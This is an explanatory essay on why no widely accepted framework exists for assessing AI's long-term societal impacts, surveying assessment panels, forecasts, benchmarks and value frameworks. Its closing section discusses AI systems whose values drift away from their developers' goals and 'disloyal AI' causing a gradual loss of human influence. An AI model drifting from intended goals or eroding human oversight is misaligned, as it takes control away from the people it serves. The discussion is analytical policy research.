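# Assessing the Long-Term Implications of Artificial Intelligence: Why No Framework Is Widely Accepted and What One Would Need

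## What a long-term assessment of AI is, and what has been tried

A long-term assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is an organised attempt to work out how AI will change society over decades, and how confident anyone can be about the answer. Governments want such assessments because they have to make decisions now about schools, weapons and research budgets, and the results will depend on how AI develops. An assessment framework is an agreed procedure that sets which outcomes the assessors examine, what evidence they use, how they combine it and how they report their uncertainty. Two teams that follow the same framework can compare their answers and, if the answers differ, find the step where the difference arose.

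A forecast is narrower than a long-term assessment because it estimates only when something will happen or how likely it is. In a 2023 survey, for example, the median AI researcher gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, point out that a probability alone is of little help to a decision-maker who needs to know whether a policy would change it. Tests of a model's abilities are narrower still, because evaluators set the model problems and score the results, which shows what one system could do under test conditions. An impact assessment is a structured review of the likely effects of one system or project on people, usually before or during its use. A hospital might carry one out before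 buying software that reads X-rays. Even many careful reviews like this could miss effects that appear only when thousands of organisations use AI at once, such as a change in which trades young people can enter.

### Which effects count as long-term

A long-term impact is an effect of AI on society that is large and lasts for decades or longer, whenever it begins. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) use a stricter definition, which covers only effects that many future generations would feel. They suggest that the "far future" starts roughly 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology. An effect can meet their definition in three ways. It can make a global catastrophe or human extinction more or less likely. It can lock in an important feature of the world for an extremely long time, as when AI helps a totalitarian regime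 to persist. It can also cause what they call a trajectory change, a lasting shift in how good the world is at every later date, such as the elimination of all disease.

Both definitions depend on how long the effect lasts. A government that used AI to entrench itself this year would count if it were still in power in 2130, whereas a product that appeared in 2060 and vanished by 2065 would not, however remarkable it was. A long-term assessment therefore has to cover the present too, since a lasting change may already have started and may still look small. Cases where AI makes something happen earlier are harder to classify. Clarke and Whittlestone do not treat faster development as a separate category, because they find the arguments for it less certain, but they allow that an earlier breakthrough could have very lasting effects if, for example, it averted a pandemic.

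They expect effects on this scale because AI looks like a general purpose technology, a term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity that spread unusually widely, prompt complementary inventions and leave a great deal of room for improvement. General-purpose AI is a separate term for AI systems that can perform, or that people can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks, such as a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes code and tutors children. Such systems became practical only recently. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, wrote that a general-purpose capability of this sort "remains science fiction". They reasoned that driving a car and folding laundry call for very different algorithms. Both were leading AI researchers who had just helped to run a major assessment. A framework meant to last for decades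 has to remain useful when AI changes this much.

### Capability, deployment and societal transformation

Much confusion about AI's future comes from people using the same name for different events they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability means a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment means organisations have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI's effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

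Software writing shows how far apart the stages can be. On capability, Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent testing organisation, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete software tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half of the time. Newer models can complete longer tasks. Deployment was more uneven. A United Nations University summary of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford's yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in some form. However, adoption of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, was still in single digits in most business functions.

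The evidence on transformation conflicts. UNU's summary reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a related measurement by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, covering workers of the same age in programming, customer service and other occupations where AI already does part of the work. By June 2026, their employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. But a 2026 study by Anthropic found no extra unemployment in such occupations, only slower hiring of young people, and research in Denmark found no effect on earnings or hours. These results can all be true. A firm that stops recruiting juniors lowers their employment in that trade, but if the people it would have hired find other work, unemployment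 need not rise. They don't show whether a lasting change has begun. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence on productivity across the whole economy as early and mixed, although gains in narrow tasks are measurable.

The length of the gaps between stages is disputed. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help speed up its own deployment, so they warn against assuming that the old delays will recur. Their practical point holds either way: a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A similar problem appears within the 2023 survey, where the median date for the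 full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as ability, was 2116, 69 years after the date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

### What has been tried

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. AAAI asked the members to address the myths and potential realities behind public anxieties about AI, and to consider whether research guidelines or policies on autonomous systems would be worthwhile. One group examined long-run fears, another examined nearer problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and another examined law and ethics. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), recorded overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever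 more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-run fears suggested outreach to explain how unlikely such outcomes were.

The interim report contains no probabilities, no dates by which events might prove the panel wrong and no plan for a second look, which would soon have been useful. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no high urgency for action. Five years afterwards, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, chiefly because machine perception had started to work.

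The next project, known as AI100, was designed to repeat its assessment. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the project to the AAAI panel, whose questions it describes as having proved too large for a single study to settle. Stanford University agreed in 2014 to host the programme for a century. A standing committee frames the questions, and about every five years it recruits a new panel of researchers to answer them.

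The first panel, of 17 members, reported in September 2016 on eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport to entertainment, looking 15 years back and 15 years ahead. Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Stone, who chaired the panel, acknowledge its limits. AI was entering daily life so fast that they had to compress the schedule, and the membership was less varied by region and discipline than they wanted. The focus on cities excluded military uses. The panel also concentrated on specialised systems and deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. As a result, its account of the near future was sober but left out most of the extreme outcomes that a long-term assessment is meant to examine.

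The third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, explains that the panel answered 12 standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. One of the report's main conclusions is that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would now be. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the notice of a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also mentions the question of why insiders underestimated how much progress would come from simply scaling up the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Few bodies publicly revisit their own predictions, and doing so is the most valuable thing the study has added. However, AI100 describes its questions and the interval between reports as fixed but describes no fixed method for answering the questions,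 so a reader cannot easily tell whether a new answer reflects changes in the world or in the panel.

Clarke and Whittlestone started by asking which effects of AI could matter for the far future at all. They surveyed papers on AI's effects on society, kept the potential impacts that fitted one of their routes to lasting importance, and grouped them into five areas: science, cooperation, power, knowledge and values. They describe possible effects and raise open questions, but do not estimate how likely or how large any effect is. They say it is far from clear even whether the overall effect will be good or bad.

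Governments became seriously involved at the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which produced the plan for what became the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, especially its risks. The first full edition came out in January 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual report to keep up. A second edition followed in February 2026. The series gives governments a common body of evidence about one class of AI system, but it does not give them a procedure for weighing AI's benefits and harms to society over decades.

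The United Nations has the widest remit. According to UN News (2026), the General Assembly set up a scientific panel in 2025 with 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and have no regulatory role. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven domains, including economics, security, human rights and child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The panel has so far provided a common starting point for discussion, but has not yet published a method for projecting those seven domains over decades.

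### What "widely accepted" would mean

A framework would count as widely accepted if it met four conditions. Assessors in different countries and disciplines would examine the same core outcomes. They would use the same methods, or be able to state how their methods differed. Their results would be comparable with one another and with those of earlier rounds. And governments would use the results in making decisions. The assessors would not have to agree on their conclusions. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more valuable to decision-makers than consensus, provided it is clear whether the experts differ over facts, theories or values. A shared procedure is one way to make that clear.

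Judging from the record, no existing framework appears to meet the conditions. Different bodies have assessed different outcomes: eight areas of city life in 2016, five areas of lasting change in 2022, the risks of general-purpose AI from 2023, and seven domains in 2026. Their methods have ranged from panel discussion to literature survey to the synthesis of published evidence. Forecasts are hard to compare even on the much narrower question of when human-level AI will arrive. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put it at about 2033, some 14 years before the researchers' median forecast. But the site's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions, so the gap can't be read as a simple disagreement about the future.

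Sarma and colleagues call the forecasting methods nascent, with few resolved forecasts to check them against and little independent validation of the influential models. Their review supports the wider claim only in part, because it covers only forecasts of human-level AI, it is not systematic, and by their own account language models drafted most of the text. But it is consistent with Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), which reports a widening gap between how fast AI is advancing and the ability to measure and manage it.

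The condition on government use is the closest to being met. The first AI100 report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and governments commissioned the two international efforts. Still, the third AI100 panel found AI governance fragmented, with little consensus among states on its direction. Ministers have more to read than in 2009, but no agreed way to use it to make decisions.

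A framework that met all four conditions would need several parts. Assessors have to choose which outcomes to assess, over what period, and by what standard to judge them. They have to record what AI is already doing, collect expert judgement, model how progress in AI affects the economy, and estimate the risk of severe or irreversible harm. Where they cannot quantify outcomes, they build scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures. Somebody then has to turn all this into decisions, test it against events, and organise the work so that governments and academic disciplines will trust it. A weakness in one part affects the others. An excellent model of economic growth is of little use to assessors who worry mainly about political power, and a panel that never checks its old predictions cannot know which of its experts to believe.

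## Why no method has been widely accepted

Surveys, economic models and scenarios each have their own weaknesses, but some difficulties affect every method of assessing AI's long-term effects. These difficulties arise from how fast AI changes and from who holds the evidence about it, so a better survey or model would not remove them.

### Evidence that arrives too late

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI's capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects on society. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that fails or does harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The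 two accounts are not independent, because the UN report cites the first report on this point, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel.

One example is AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Bengio and colleagues report that these apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness and withdrawal from other people. Researchers have only begun to follow users over time. A ten-year study started today could establish a good deal about how the chatbots of 2026 affected teenagers, but teenagers would be using something else by 2036.

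The dilemma also leads people to disagree about methods. Studies that follow the people affected produce more reliable findings, but often too late to inform the decision. Experts can give estimates immediately, but with little evidence to base them on. Assessors who mainly worry about false alarms will prefer the studies, while those who mainly worry about missing a real danger will prefer the estimates. Both preferences are reasonable, so neither group has a strong reason to accept the other's method.

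Governments could avoid part of the dilemma by acting early and learning from the results, but so far they have learned little. The United Nations panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and finds that few include ways to measure their real-world effects. Some have no measuring tools, and others track only what an organisation puts in rather than what changes as a result.

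### Adding up individual effects

The United Nations panel names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, two of them economic. The first is whether AI's gains in particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. Forecasts differ widely because forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new kinds of task it will create. The second is jobs. Economies have created new work in the past, but the panel finds no guarantee that the new work will be good or widely shared.

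Basic evidence is limited in three more areas. Nobody measures AI's use of energy, water and minerals in a standard way from manufacture to disposal. The supply chain runs across many countries, from mining to discarded hardware, and its full effects need further study. There is little evidence on whether governance instruments work. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological and chemical agents, but does not know how large the danger of misuse is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberately created pandemic.

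The seventh gap matters most for a long-term assessment. Researchers poorly understand how individuals' interactions with AI lead to outcomes for society, such as how well citizens can tell what is true, whether they take part in public life and how far communities hold together. According to the panel, the existing evidence consists of "snapshots" (product usage figures, documented harms and case studies) that do not show how effects accumulate over time.

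More snapshots would not be enough, because effects on individuals do not simply add up. A job applicant who uses AI to write a better covering letter gains an advantage, but if every applicant does the same, the advantage disappears and employers may stop reading the letters. A study of individual applicants would record the benefit but miss the change in how firms hire. Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that many small losses of independent judgement could together pass a threshold and weaken institutions, for example by leaving people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. They call such effects highly speculative and note that researchers lack empirical methods for detecting them.

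Even individual effects are hard to measure. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with the AI tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster, so a survey of them would have indicated a speedup instead of a slowdown.

### Measures that wear out

Assessors need a measure that stays informative if they are to compare one decade with another, but tests of AI capability rarely stay informative for long. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare models. Once the best models solve nearly all of the problems, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart or measure further progress.

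Epoch AI, a research organisation, designed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to resist this. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that more than 60 mathematicians helped to write unpublished problems, and that the leading models at first solved under 2 percent of them. As models improved, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by doing several weeks of research and condensing the result into a question that a computer could mark. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, and Epoch suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

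Those two scores come from different versions of the test. After OpenAI found more errors in the problems than expected, Epoch used AI models to flag suspect ones and asked mathematicians to check them. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. These repairs may explain some of the climb from 5 percent to 97.6, but not all of it. On the old version, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. On the new version, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75 percent for GPT-5.5.

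Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a later, harder set of 68 problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of them and four other models solved none. An assessor cannot plot that 3 percent score on the same graph as the 97.6 percent score on Tier 4, because the tests measure different things. The new one requires a computer-checkable proof or disproof of an open question, whereas Tier 4 required answers that the problem writers already knew.

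Measures of AI use also become less informative as adoption spreads. 88 percent of surveyed organisations already use AI in some form, so that figure cannot rise much further, even if firms hand over far more of their work to AI.

Benchmark scores can also be misleading well before they reach the maximum. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. For reasons like this, the United Nations panel wants evaluators to assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users.

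### Near-term and long-term camps

Researchers also disagree about which effects deserve attention. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) describes a split between "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI that may come later. He traces the split to the field's early decades, when researchers predicted human-level machines, failed to build them and mostly turned to narrow, practical systems. Talking about the far future then seemed to put a researcher's respectability at risk. Some futurists carried on because general intelligence was their scientific ambition. Others reasoned that future lives count equally and may greatly outnumber present ones.

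The dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study its future risks sharpened after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far surpass people. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, called such warnings a distraction from the discrimination that existing algorithms may already cause. The two groups also tend to need different evidence. Someone who studies biased software in criminal courts can examine sentencing records, but no superintelligence exists to study, so researchers concerned with future risks rely more on theory and forecasts. A method designed for one group's questions can easily look irrelevant or unscientific to the other.

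Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate questions, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its impacts are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. People who don't separate these questions misunderstand each other's arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Their actual disagreement was about how important and how feasible it was to work on the risk now.

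The labels also leave out some subjects. If "long-term" means advanced AI, researchers may neglect the long-term impacts of current AI, such as inequalities that today's algorithms make permanent or gradual changes in what people expect to keep private.

Baum would instead distinguish "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, from "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Societalists from both existing camps could work together on professional norms, technical research and policies that would improve any kind of AI. This might make the camps better allies, but they would still lack a common method because, as Baum accepts, societalists would disagree about which impacts to focus on. The four dimensions are more useful in practice because a team can state where each outcome it studies lies on all of them.

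Institutions still divide up the subject. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping the first edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They leave these broader concerns to bodies like the United Nations panel, whose mandate excludes military uses. Both groups have good reasons for these limits, but neither covers the whole subject.

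### Disagreement about what is being forecast

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the breadth of human abilities, but forecasters do not agree on what would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions. One requires AI to be able to do most economically valuable work, another requires it to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and a third requires it to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

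This became a practical problem in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as suggesting that people might one day look back on GPT-6 Astra as the moment AGI was created. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit whose puzzle test Astra had nearly completed, pointed out that a near-perfect score on closed puzzles would not prove AGI. Unless a forecaster defined AGI in advance, nobody can tell whether Brockman's claim, if correct, would confirm the forecast.

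Stricter definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The target was unusually clear, yet a quarter of the experts gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter only 30 percent. By September 2026, henry was already mentioning Millennium problems among those Astra had solved.

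Sarma and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to three empirical questions. The first is whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up current methods. This should become clearer as they spend $10 billion or more on training single models and researchers see whether those models can handle truly new tasks. The second, which is harder to settle, is how fast such AI would spread through the economy. If firms adopt AI quickly but productivity hardly moves, economists can conclude either that AI does little for the economy or that firms are still making the investments that have to come before the gains. The third is how fast AI would keep improving once it reached human level. The most informative evidence is how much AI research AI already does, but that information is mostly in the private records of AI companies.

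### Evidence that developers control

Outsiders lack more than those records. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. They have some legitimate reasons, such as security and protecting intellectual property. But independent scientists can seldom repeat the work, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Companies also have internal models that are more capable than their public ones, so an outside assessor is usually studying a less capable model than the best available inside the company.

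FrontierMath shows how this dependence can damage trust even where nobody has found cheating. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Epoch AI now publishes details of OpenAI's access. When GPT-5.4 appeared, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in use, and Epoch held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant.

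Developers' scores can also be hard to compare with anyone else's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's early results differed from Epoch's: better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Outsiders could not tell which it was. Live Science reports that on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a specialised harness, the software that connects a model to a test, but 62.7 percent with the standard one. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, though the higher one reflects what it can do with favourable support.

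Independent testing is expensive and often requires the developer's cooperation. Epoch AI ran its 68 open problems on a version of Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing and solved five of the problems. Epoch also says that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they obtained them. Assessment panels could recruit company researchers to fill such gaps, but those researchers would have conflicts of interest.

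### Is the field merely young?

A simpler explanation for the lack of agreement is that the field has not had time to mature. Sarma and colleagues liken AGI forecasting to climate projection in its early days and contrast it with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups have refined their models for decades. If they are right, agreement may come in time, as it did in much of climate science.

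Climate scientists, however, had two advantages. They share a physical theory. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation in the same way everywhere, and every model has to conserve energy. They also have long records of quantities whose meaning has stayed the same. Thermometer readings allow estimates of the global average temperature back to about 1850, and continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began in 1958. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, had published three full assessments by 2001. Organised assessment of AI began with the AAAI panel in 2008 and still lacks a common basis of this kind 18 years later.

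AI's closest equivalent to a physical theory is its scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, but researchers have no comparable law for predicting how a model's performance will affect wages or elections. Climate assessors face the same limit when they study society. They cannot use physics to predict how much fuel people will burn, so they use scenarios. Much of an AI assessment consists of these harder questions about society.

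Macroeconomics is a more encouraging comparison. Economists have no physical law to rely on either, but governments have collected the same core statistics for decades, and rival groups can test their models against that data. Some of the obstacles to assessing AI should shrink in a similar way if researchers follow the same users for years, more teams build models and check one another's, and forecasters settle on definitions and wait for more of their forecasts to come due. The near-term and long-term camps may also disagree less as advanced AI becomes present-day AI.

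Other obstacles will remain as the field matures. As long as AI changes faster than researchers can study it, evidence will arrive late and tests will stop being useful. Access to developers' evidence depends on law and negotiation, and rising training costs could make independent checks even harder. Published forecasts will still influence the investment and policy they are about, and people will continue to disagree about values. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that the field may be in what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers lack shared standards for what counts as evidence. If so, more data alone might not settle their disputes.

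Waiting could even make some evidence impossible to collect. To learn how AI affects people, researchers need to compare those who use it with those who do not, and the United Nations panel reports that more than a billion people already use conversational AI every week. Unless someone records how people learn, work and form opinions while many still do so without AI, later researchers will have little to compare their findings with.

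## Choosing the outcomes, the time horizon and the standard of value

Assessors cannot record every way AI might change people's lives, so they have to choose which outcomes to look for. They also have to choose a period to cover and a standard for judging which outcomes are better. Two teams with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions if they make different choices.

### Listing the outcomes

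Clarke and Whittlestone trace causal pathways within each of their five areas. In science, AI that generates ideas and runs experiments around the clock could speed up biotechnology. People with little expertise might then be able to make dangerous pathogens before governments had rules to stop them. In cooperation, AI could help one state find and destroy another's hidden nuclear launch sites, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that discourages a first strike.

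AI could concentrate power by taking over most work. Wages could then shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy, leaving the few people who own the AI in control of the future. They could use AI surveillance to suppress opposition. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions.

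Clarke and Whittlestone's fourth area is epistemics, which covers how a society produces and judges information. AI tools that tailor their arguments to each listener could split the public into groups with no trusted sources in common, and many people might then ignore health advice in the next pandemic. The last area, values, rests on the claim that competition has shaped societies more than deliberate choice has. Japan's rulers largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated order for over 200 years, but from 1853 the threat of Western colonisation forced them to take guns up again. AI that made promises between rivals more credible could ease this pressure, and people could spend the resources saved on whatever they valued most.

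An assessor can monitor the early steps of such a pathway, for example by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, long before anyone can observe the final outcome.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, sort outcomes by the size of the change instead of by subject. At minimum, the change must be "practically irreversible", meaning that no group would have the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could cause such a change in one domain, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. It is "transformative" if the change could reach most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI could also alter the basic measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

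These levels make it easier to say what someone means by "AI will transform society". But sorting outcomes this way requires guessing what people will be able to undo. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because they consider it reversible, given how much progress humanity has made against such bias over the past century. Prunkl and Whittlestone, by contrast, gave inequalities that algorithms make permanent as an example of a neglected long-term impact. Settling this disagreement would require evidence about how long such bias lasts.

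The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, made its lists with a group of AI experts. They began with 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and on actionability. Importance combined the size of the potential effects with their probability. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded governments could achieve if they had the political will, and the OECD suggested that members think about the next 10 to 20 years. OECD staff then sketched desirable and undesirable futures using the items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and scored in the top half of the actionability scale.

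By June 2024, the OECD had settled on 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and was drafting a report on the ten most important of each. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) came out that November, and the OECD's summary, *AI's potential futures*, gives the final lists. The benefits include faster science, economic growth, better healthcare and education, and more accountable institutions. The risks include cyberattacks, disinformation, excessive concentration of power, and failures in critical systems such as electricity supply.

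Inequality is on both lists because AI might reduce it or make it worse. Assessors could avoid such duplication by stating each outcome as a quantity that can rise or fall, such as the share of income that goes to the poorest half of the population. Some members of the group warned that people favour what they already know, which may be one reason risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Others pointed out that an item with a low actionability score is hard to act on but not necessarily a low priority. If assessors of long-term effects drop the outcomes that governments cannot yet influence, they may drop a lasting one for which nobody has found a remedy.

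### Significance, persistence and contingency

Assessors still need a way to compare, say, a deep but short recession with a mild loss of privacy that lasts for centuries. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, do this by splitting the value of an outcome into three factors. They consider an event, such as a government's decision, and a feature of the world that the event affects, such as mass surveillance. T is how long the feature lasts if the event happens. ΔT is how much longer that is than it would have lasted otherwise, and ΔV is the difference the event makes to the total value, good or bad, that the feature contributes. The factors are then:

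- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per year over the extra years
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T, the share of the feature's duration that depends on the event

When assessors multiply the factors, T and ΔT cancel out, which leaves the change in value:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a badly managed switch to AI causes a slump in employment that does 100 units of harm a year for five years and would not otherwise have happened. Suppose also that a government passes a law letting an AI system read everyone's private messages. The law does 4 units of harm a year for 400 years, but if this government had not passed it, the same law would have been passed 300 years later.

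| Outcome (invented numbers) | Significance (harm per year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in employment | 100 | 5 | 1 | 500 |
| Surveillance law, otherwise 300 years later | 4 | 400 | 0.75 | 1,200 |
| Surveillance law, otherwise 50 years later | 4 | 400 | 0.125 | 200 |

The law does more than twice as much harm as the slump, although it does far less in any single year. The last row shows how much this result depends on contingency. If another government would have passed the law within 50 years anyway, passing it now matters less than the slump. Contingency is the hardest factor to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

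A lasting effect may also be trivial. The QWERTY keyboard dates from the 1870s and will probably survive for a long time, but its slightly awkward arrangement of letters does little harm.

The formula works best when an event mainly changes how long something lasts. If AI made an existing dictatorship harsher without prolonging it, ΔT would be zero and significance would be undefined. For such cases, MacAskill and colleagues offer another version, in which significance is the average value per year given the event (V / T) and contingency is the share of the total value that depends on the event (ΔV / V). Suppose a regime would last 50 years either way, and AI raises its harm from 2 units a year to 5. Significance is 5, persistence is 50 and contingency is 0.6, and multiplying them gives the correct total of 150 extra units of harm.

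Uncertainty makes the calculation easier to get wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a surveillance law has a 90 percent chance of lasting 10 years at 1 unit of harm a year, and a 10 percent chance of becoming entrenched and lasting 1,000 years at 10 units a year. None of this harm would occur if the law were not passed. The expected harm is 1,009 units, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. An assessor who averaged the factors separately would multiply an average significance of 1.9 units a year by an average persistence of 109 years and get 207 units, about a fifth of the right answer, because this method ignores that the law is harshest in the case where it lasts longest. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this mistake by first calculating the expected total value and the expected duration, then deriving the factors from those.

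Assessors would judge an event as a whole by adding up its effects on every feature of the world. MacAskill and colleagues accept that features whose values can simply be added may often be hard to find. For instance, an assessor who entered the surveillance law under both "power" and "values" in Clarke and Whittlestone's list would count some of the harm twice.

### Whether AI could make institutions last

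Most of the harm in the surveillance example depends on a law surviving for centuries, which few laws have done. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could make institutions durable enough to lock in who rules, or what values they enforce, for a very long time. Institutions have changed in the past because leaders died, successors wanted different things, and rebels or foreign rivals overthrew them. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact record of its goals, pursue them using AI that neither aged nor changed its aims, and defend itself against opponents. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely.

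The premise about storage is the strongest. Engineers already keep several copies of important data and use error-correcting codes to repair damage. But a perfectly preserved text still needs interpretation, and American judges have disagreed about the same constitutional clauses for more than two centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose preserving the interpreters too, as AI systems that understand what the founders meant and can rule on new cases.

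It is less certain that such systems would remain loyal. Clarke and Whittlestone point out that today's training methods do not guarantee that an AI system will keep pursuing the goal its developers intended. If its values consist of many loosely connected habits, as human values seem to, new experiences could gradually shift them. The institution could regularly reset its AI to an earlier version, but that version would have to handle new threats with outdated knowledge. Disloyal AI could lead to a gradual loss of human influence, so it would not necessarily leave people free.

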